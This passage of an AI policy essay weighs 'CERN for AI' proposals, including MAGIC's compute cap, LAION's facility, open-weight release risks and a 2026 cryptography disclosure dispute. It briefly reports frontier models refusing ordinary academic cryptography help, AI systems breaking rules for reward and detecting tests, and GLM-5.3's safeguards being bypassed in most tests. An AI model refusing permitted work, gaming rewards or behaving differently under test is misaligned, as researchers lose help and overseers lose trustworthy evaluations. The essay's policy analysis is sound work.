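A training run at LAION's proposed facility would pass the legal limit within seven hours, and a 100-day run would use about 350 times the computation allowed. So the governments LAION petitioned could not both build the facility as intended and join MAGIC.

The facility could still legally retrain BLOOM from scratch, which would take less than three hours. But it couldn't train another Apertus 70B, which needed nearly seven times as much compute as MAGIC would allow. The Swiss universities would have exceeded the limit after about nine days of training on all 4,096 of their accelerators. One of the EU's large gigafactories, which the Commission has also compared to CERN, could exceed it in about seven hours after its planned expansion.

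Hausenloy and colleagues chose their compute limit to suit the frontier models of 2023, and a government could set a higher limit today. That would reduce the conflict but not remove it. Under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, LAION's facility could train legally for about 29 days. But LAION wanted the facility to train frontier models, so any limit low enough to stop companies at the frontier would stop LAION too.

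Apertus also shows how hard it would be to write such a law. For version 1.5, the Swiss team trained the existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just under MAGIC's limit. If the law counted each run separately, a developer could legally build a very large model by splitting its training into runs that each stayed under the limit. If it counted all the earlier training as well, anyone who downloaded Apertus and adjusted it even slightly would be over the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify which method they would use.

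### Why borrow CERN's name?

The best-documented reason is that an exclusive developer would have a similar form to CERN, with many governments paying for expensive equipment and sharing the results. Sastry and colleagues define "CERN for AI" by this form, and the Institute for Law & AI puts joint research and international monopolies in the same chapter. A reader who considers only the laboratory's funding and staff may not notice that an exclusive developer, unlike CERN, needs a worldwide ban.

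Hogarth gave a different reason, which was to remove the profit motive. This also applies to both kinds of body, and it may appeal to people who distrust the large AI companies. But a public laboratory removes the profit motive only from its own work, and the companies would keep theirs unless governments banned them.

Some writers may also confuse physical concentration with a legal right. The evidence is MAGIC's first footnote and the change in the meaning of "exclusive" from one sentence to the next. But this confusion is only an inference. Hausenloy and colleagues correctly attribute CERN's control to physical concentration in their footnote, and they may have just wanted an example of a laboratory with unique equipment.

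CERN's prestige is another plausible explanation, but this is an inference, since nobody in these debates says they chose the name for its good reputation. Chatham House describes an international research coalition as "inspired by the scale and collaborative spirit of CERN", which is a comment on CERN's reputation more than its legal structure. Familiarity probably helps too. The foreword to Microsoft's *Global Governance* describes how the acronyms of international institutions began to fill discussions of AI policy, and the book has chapters on CERN, the IAEA and the body that sets rules for aviation. CERN is by far the most appealing of these names. A "Baruch Plan for AI" would be harder for a politician to promote, because the original plan needs explaining and it failed.

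Calling an exclusive developer a "CERN" is misleading because it suggests that governments have already tried something similar and that it worked. Governments have never given an international body the sole right to develop a major technology.

### The argument for an exclusive developer

An argument for exclusivity could still be sound even if its supporters chose the wrong precedent. It has four main premises, although supporters don't always set them out in this order:

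1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers in a race can't afford to be careful.
3. One more laboratory adds one more racer.
4. Only a ban on everyone else will end the race.

To support the first premise, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point to existing systems that have knowingly broken rules to get a reward, and to models that can detect when they are being tested. The political scientist James Fearon objects that superintelligence is by definition beyond what we can yet conceive of, so it is hard to say anything useful about the threat. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

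That is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore the risk, but it does much less to justify a particular legal limit. Apertus 70B is well over MAGIC's limit, yet it is weak at mathematics and anyone can already download it. Supporters could raise the limit, but Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower it over time, because better methods will let developers build the same capabilities with less compute. Both changes make sense for different reasons, which suggests compute is only a rough guide to danger.

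The second premise assumes that safety work takes time and money. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI is faster and easier to develop without it, so those who neglect safety may finish first. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. National regulation can restrain this competition within a country, but there is no world government to restrain it between countries.

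Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to race hard, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it for the sake of safety. This works only if the country is willing to do so, and Rendall and colleagues answer that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe. They add that China might react before the lead became decisive.

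They also doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence yet. China isn't obviously behaving as if it were in a race, and Washington has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China. This weakens the case for a worldwide monopoly more than they acknowledge. If the fiercest competition is between a few American companies, the American government could slow it down by itself, and an international developer would be a very roundabout solution.

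### Does a public laboratory add a racer?

The third premise is an objection to many of the shared laboratories that campaigners want. If a race is the main danger, it seems perverse to fund another competitor. LAION's facility would train frontier models and give them away, so every developer in the world could start from its results. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would keep its most dangerous work secret but would still try to strengthen Europe's position in AI.

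Rendall and colleagues describe the underlying problem as the "unilateralist's curse". When several developers decide independently whether a system is safe to build, the least cautious one determines the outcome for everybody. Suppose that there are ten developers, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

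1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40 per cent.

An eleventh developer who is no more careful than the rest raises this to 43 per cent. A public laboratory with a 1 per cent chance of error would raise it to about 40.7 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and real developers copy each other's mistakes instead of making independent ones. Even so, the example shows that one more careful laboratory adds very little risk to a field that is already crowded. Going from ten developers to one changes the risk far more, cutting it from 40 per cent to 5 in this example. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a much better argument for closing the existing laboratories than for refusing to open a public one.

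The calculation leaves out the laboratory's effect on everyone else. The laboratory could add far more risk by frightening companies into moving faster, or by publishing methods that make dangerous systems cheaper to build, than it would through its own mistakes. This worry is reasonable for an open frontier laboratory, but it applies much less to a safety centre or a centre that gives biologists computing time, because neither is trying to build the most capable model.

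Defenders of a shared frontier laboratory can reply that it might calm the race. Ho and colleagues suggest that individual countries would fear falling behind less if a neutral coalition had strong AI of its own. Sastry and colleagues imagine rival governments building trust by raising their contributions in small, matching steps, since the more each one contributes, the less likely it is to be hiding a project of similar size.

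This would work only if the contributions were so large that members had to give up most of their own development. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would cost far less each year than Microsoft alone was spending on data centres in 2024. The United States could easily support a laboratory of that size and continue racing. A shared laboratory on the scale campaigners have proposed would therefore probably do little to end the race, though it need not speed it up much either.

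### Would a ban on everyone else end the race?

Supporters of an exclusive developer conclude from this that governments have to stop other developers. Hausenloy and colleagues think that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could cover most advanced AI development, and that an international treaty could follow. Such restrictions are more practical for advanced AI than for most technologies because few organisations have enough chips to develop it.

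But the four premises support only the ban, and don't explain why the world should have one authorised developer instead of none. The 2025 draft agreement would prohibit everyone from building superintelligence until it could be made safe. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because none of them would benefit from an AI beyond human control. MAGIC needs a fifth premise, that somebody should continue to build such systems and can do so safely.

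Hausenloy and colleagues answer that countries need a reason to join. A treaty that offers new medicines and a share of the profits is more attractive than one that only forbids things. But they expect the first benefits to come from specialised scientific systems, and they promise that specialised systems will remain legal outside MAGIC. For the first few years, countries could therefore get similar benefits without MAGIC. The general-purpose systems that only MAGIC could provide would arrive later, if at all.

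A ban would be hard to enforce with or without an authorised developer. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, governments would have to keep extending the rules. The 2025 draft, for example, restricts research into general AI methods and more efficient chips as well as large training runs. Inspections could also take a long time to establish. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the IAEA dates from 1957 but did not gain its strongest inspection powers until 1997.

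Supporters can reply that a ban doesn't have to last forever. If it delayed dangerous systems by ten years, researchers could use that time to learn how to control them. This is a sensible argument for an imperfect ban, provided the countries that obey it don't fall behind those that cheat.

The risk of abuse is specific to the exclusive developer, because a government or a group of insiders that seized it would face no rival developers. Forethought warns that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become "a de facto world government", and a legal monopoly would remove its remaining competitors in advance. A single successful theft from a monopoly would also release the most dangerous models in the world.

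Hausenloy and colleagues would distribute the benefits among all members, but a share of the profits would not protect members from a government that had taken control of the laboratory. They could have borrowed CERN's voting rules to address this, but those would be difficult to transfer. Germany accepts having the same vote as Estonia over a particle accelerator, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept equal votes over the world's only advanced AI.

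## Could a shared laboratory stay open and shared?

Unlike MAGIC, a shared laboratory would leave its rivals free to work, so whoever controlled it would not control all advanced AI. But it could become less shared over time. This would probably begin with a decision not to release something. The laboratory might then publish a little less and admit fewer people each year, until only a handful of governments had much use of it.

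### What open release gives away

A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can block a customer who misuses it, or repair the model for everyone at once. After an open release it can do neither, because people can keep running their own copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". It adds that the developer can no longer see who is using the model, and that users can destroy its safeguards by training it a little further, sometimes by accident. Altered copies then spread as easily as the original. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

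In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues judged that existing models were arguably not yet capable of the most extreme harms, but expected that some later ones would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Cybersecurity has since become the main test case, because in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model good at breaking into computers.

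In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 and about $1,000 of compute to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users' computers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but a US government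 testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field.

These tests also support openness. At least four outside organisations published assessments of GLM-5.3 within three months of its release, and nobody needed Z.ai's permission because the weights were available. METR, by contrast, had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public report. But outsiders can find a fault in an open model more easily than anyone can fix it. Although Z.ai can publish a repaired version, people running the old one have to choose to install it, and attackers will keep using the old one.

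Nathan Lambert, who has long argued for open models, wrote in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an earlier model with similar skills, had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but "an acceleration" rather than a completely new kind of danger. A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people in the industry called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might understate the expensive work ahead. The disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders also use AI to find and report flaws.

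Openness also makes people less dependent on a few companies. Tse and colleagues argue that it lowers the barriers for new businesses, though three of them work at Z.ai and have a commercial interest in this argument. They also note that the largest models take so much compute to run and adapt that many attackers can't use them, though many small businesses can't either.

### How much would a public laboratory's release add?

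The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Another model like Apertus would add almost no risk, because people can already download the weights of much stronger Chinese models.

A frontier model would be different, though perhaps not for long. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Holding back a frontier model would therefore probably give defenders only months, but those months can be valuable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. This is good evidence for delaying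 some releases, but not for keeping a model closed permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, which matters when a laboratory justifies a release by saying that a rival has already released something similar.

A public laboratory could also improve its options by developing safeguards that still work after a model's weights are released. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), companies have little incentive to do this research, and it is unclear how well the safeguards will work. The weak commercial incentive makes the research a suitable use of public money, as long as plans don't depend on its success.

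### One model in three stages

LAION's petition would confine dangerous work to graded safety laboratories and publish the results. Schuhmann and colleagues expected outsiders to spot problems faster this way. Publishing is reasonable if a finding is a warning or a countermeasure but dangerous if it is a method of attack, and the petition has no rule for that case.

The Centre for Future Generations would restrict the models instead. Its plan, which draws on Seger and colleagues, has three stages: open release, licences for qualified companies, and a service the laboratory runs itself. Suppose the laboratory trains a series of models to find and repair faults in software. Version 1 catches common mistakes, Version 2 finds serious flaws that experts have missed, and Version 3 can turn those flaws into working attacks.

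| | Version 1: open weights | Version 2: licensed weights | Version 3: laboratory's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who studies how models work | Downloads the weights | Loses the weights and can only send questions | Can send questions if the laboratory accepts her |
| Hospital | Runs the model on its own computers | Sends its code to a licensed company | Sends its code to the laboratory |
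| Start-up | Builds on the model for free | Buys access from a possible competitor | Buys access from the laboratory |
| Large security company | Has the same access as everyone else | Holds the weights and sells access | Loses the weights and becomes a customer |
| Member governments | Share control of something anyone can copy | Share control of the licences | Share control of the weights and perhaps the profits |

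Everyone keeps Version 1, since the laboratory can't take it back, but it will slowly become obsolete. The student loses most at the second stage. Her research depends on examining the model's internals, but the plan offers licences to companies that help fund the laboratory, and her university probably can't afford to contribute. Seger and colleagues suggest special access for researchers and auditors, which would help her.

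The laboratory would have a stronger financial reason to close a model with each stage, because the Centre expects that the final stage could bring in more than the research programmes cost.

The plan also doesn't describe any return to openness. Seger and colleagues expect some models to become safe to release as society's defences improve. On current trends, an open-weight equivalent of Version 2 might appear within about seven months, after which the licence would mostly protect the income. The laboratory could review each closed model every six months and release it unless it found that release would still add serious danger.

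### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Neither plan would have worked well for a 2026 case in which the dangerous thing was a piece of mathematics. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, called for a faster move to newer encryption that should also resist quantum computers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), US agencies said the same day that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

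Three days later the companies said in a joint statement that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

Reports conflict on what the government asked AI companies to do. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, then confine it to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, but VandeHei did not know whether every company had agreed. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Reuters as confirming that OpenAI, Anthropic and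 Google had all agreed. The NSA has disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

A laboratory with CERN's duty to publish could not properly have kept the mathematics secret for good. But immediate publication would have shown attackers where to look while banks and hospitals still relied on the weak systems. Because CERN's Convention sets no deadline, the laboratory could have claimed for decades that it was only delaying publication.

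The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, with time to fix deployed systems, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

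Her distinction suggests a duty to publish with a limited delay. The laboratory would promptly announce that it had found a weakness and give the details to people who could fix it. It would publish those details by a fixed date unless an independent panel agreed to an extension. The delay might have to be long. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, after bringing the work forward from several years out, and a national tax office would probably take longer.

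A shared laboratory would also have to decide which governments to tell first. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, went to the US government. A laboratory with 25 member states could tell all of them, but then 25 intelligence services could exploit the weakness before anyone had fixed it. If it told only its host country, the other members would be paying for research that put them at a disadvantage to the host. The least bad option is probably to tell every member and the makers of the affected systems on the same day, and accept the risk of a leak.

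Meanwhile, researchers outside the companies were losing access. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), the cryptographer Paul Grubbs writes that colleagues can no longer get help from frontier models with ordinary academic work, including tasks the same models would have done weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears the restrictions could strangle independent cryptography research, which he says the NSA has tried to do at times over the past half-century. His evidence is mostly what colleagues have told him, and the restrictions were only days old when he wrote.

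Even so, his complaint is a good argument for a public laboratory that publishes its weights or guarantees access to researchers, because cryptographers could then use its models instead. A laboratory that followed the three stages might also turn them away, even though their taxes helped pay for it.

### Becoming exclusive without a ban

Governments could close most of the laboratory without ever voting to do so. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, outsiders would take very little part in programmes in the upper security tier. As models improve, more of the laboratory's ordinary research will produce something dangerous. A programme to help people write better software would have seemed harmless in 2023, but today it could produce a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Each decision to move a programme into the upper tier might be sensible, but after ten years nearly all the important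 work could be there.

Partial members, who would see only the lower tier, would get less and less for their money while the membership rules stayed the same. Full members could also lose access. The Centre wants the laboratory to be able to suspend a country's vote, withhold sensitive technology from it or expel it. Grounds for expulsion would include passing on technology without permission and "deliberate obstruction" of the laboratory's mission. The laboratory needs some such power, because one member that leaked dangerous weights could harm all the others. But obstruction is a vague charge, and a majority might use it against a government that kept voting against secrecy.

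The host country could apply pressure of its own. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. A European host could do the same to a laboratory on its territory. A treaty could protect the laboratory's buildings from searches and forbid its director to take instructions from any government, as CERN's does. But a director who needs visas for foreign staff and a new power line may find it hard to refuse an informal request from the host's security service.

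Cost could easily make the laboratory Europe's only public frontier developer, but it is less likely to make it the world's only frontier developer, because companies would continue to outspend it. If Switzerland put the money for its next supercomputer into a shared laboratory, for example, it might have no machine of its own to train another model like Apertus. A researcher whose proposal the laboratory rejected would then have no other public machine of that size to apply to.

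Governments might also give the laboratory power over other developers because it has the experts. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangers, which helps to explain why an intelligence agency is doing that job. A public laboratory with thousands of AI specialists would be an obvious place for a regulator to seek advice. The regulator might later ask it to test companies' models, and eventually to decide which of these competitors got a licence. If the laboratory set safety requirements that only a body with its computers could meet, it would be very close to an exclusive developer, even without a law naming it as one.

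### Rules that tighten in advance

The Centre for Future Generations foresees some of these pressures and proposes a Responsible Governance Plan, a set of if-then rules that would change how the laboratory makes decisions once AI reaches certain levels of capability. The outside experts on the Mission Alignment Board would lead the drafting of the plan, and the member governments would approve it. A separate safety framework, similar to those of the leading AI companies, would set the security and release standards for individual models.

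Suppose the governance plan calls for tighter controls on any model that can break into well-defended systems without human help. When a new model meets that condition, everyone on the programme might need a security clearance, and the laboratory might move the work to one site and require the governments' approval for any release. The members would have agreed to these controls beforehand so that they didn't have to negotiate them during an emergency, when the host country and the laboratory's managers would have the most influence.

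That is a considerable advantage, but the Centre's examples all add checks or restrictions, and it doesn't describe a trigger for removing them. If a similar open-weight model appeared seven months later, the clearances would protect very little, but by then the staff and the governments would be used to them. Each restriction should expire after a set period, perhaps a year, unless the members vote to renew it.

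The plan also needs somebody to decide when the laboratory has reached a trigger. The managers would have the test results, but they might want to avoid a rule that slowed their work, or invoke one that let them keep a profitable model closed. Outside evaluators would be more credible. The Centre's wider proposals to protect whistleblowers and publicly disclose what the laboratory's models can do, even during training, would help them.

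A trigger that closed a model could also strengthen outside oversight. For example, when partial members lost access, they could gain the right to appoint inspectors who would check how the laboratory used the model. The inspectors would need clearances too, so there would be only a few, but the countries that had lost access would still have someone inside the laboratory.

### What would the safeguards cost?

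A treaty duty to publish would be easy to write, but the laboratory would lose much of its licence income. It might also lose the cooperation of companies, which would hesitate to show their models to researchers who had to publish. The treaty could exempt companies' own secrets, but the laboratory could then use the exemption to leave out embarrassing evidence. Somebody would also have to enforce the duty. Only governments can take a dispute over CERN's Convention to the International Court of Justice, and an AI laboratory's member governments might all prefer secrecy. The treaty should therefore let outside researchers complain to the panel that approves delays.

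Guaranteed outside access would cost much more. Suppose the treaty reserved a fifth of the laboratory's compute for researchers elsewhere, with other scientists choosing the projects. Under the earlier estimate for the Centre's design, equipment would cost €4.8 billion a year, so that fifth would cost nearly €1 billion. A training run that takes 100 days on all the chips would take 125 days on the remaining four-fifths. The delay would hurt a laboratory trying to keep up with companies, but matter much less to one studying safety.

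Compute alone wouldn't help the student who has lost access to the weights of Version 2. She would need a secure room at the laboratory, or a remote connection that lets her examine the model without copying it. Either would need staff, and every extra person with close access would make a leak a little more likely.

Placing the data centres in several countries would protect the laboratory from its hosts, because no single government could shut it down or seize the only copy of the weights. But thieves would have more places to try. If each of five sites held a copy and had a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be

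1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6 per cent.

With copies at only two sites, it would be about 4 per cent, and neither host could reach both copies. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that two well-guarded copies would be a better compromise than five.

A separate regulator would keep the laboratory from judging its competitors. The founders could forbid the laboratory to license or inspect anyone, and require every member's consent to change that rule, as CERN's Convention does for amendments. This would cost almost nothing at first, but a single government could later block a change that all the others needed. The regulator itself would be expensive, because it would need enough compute to test models and its own specialists, who are already scarce and whom the laboratory would also want to hire. It would also have to examine the laboratory as strictly as it examined companies, which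 the member governments might dislike.

### Would such a laboratory disperse power?

A laboratory disperses power when it gives people things they can keep using without its permission, such as model weights, training data and the skills visiting researchers take home. An account on the laboratory's service does not disperse power in this way, because the laboratory can close the account or change the price.

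The effect also depends on who else has good models. A few companies, most of them American, have the best ones now. Even a fairly closed European laboratory would give European governments another supplier and weaken those companies' position a little. It would make less difference to a start-up in Brazil, which would gain one more provider whose terms it couldn't influence.

A laboratory that stayed a year or two behind the leading companies and published its weights would almost certainly disperse power. A shared laboratory would add most to the concentration of power if it succeeded at the frontier. If it had a better model than any company, offered it only through its own service and answered to a few full member governments, those governments would have a great deal of power even without banning other developers. The concentration would be worse if they also let the laboratory decide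 which companies could operate.

A frontier laboratory that delayed publication could stay open or become an exclusive developer, depending on whether the delays ended. Nobody would know which until a model that was earning the laboratory a lot of money was due for release.
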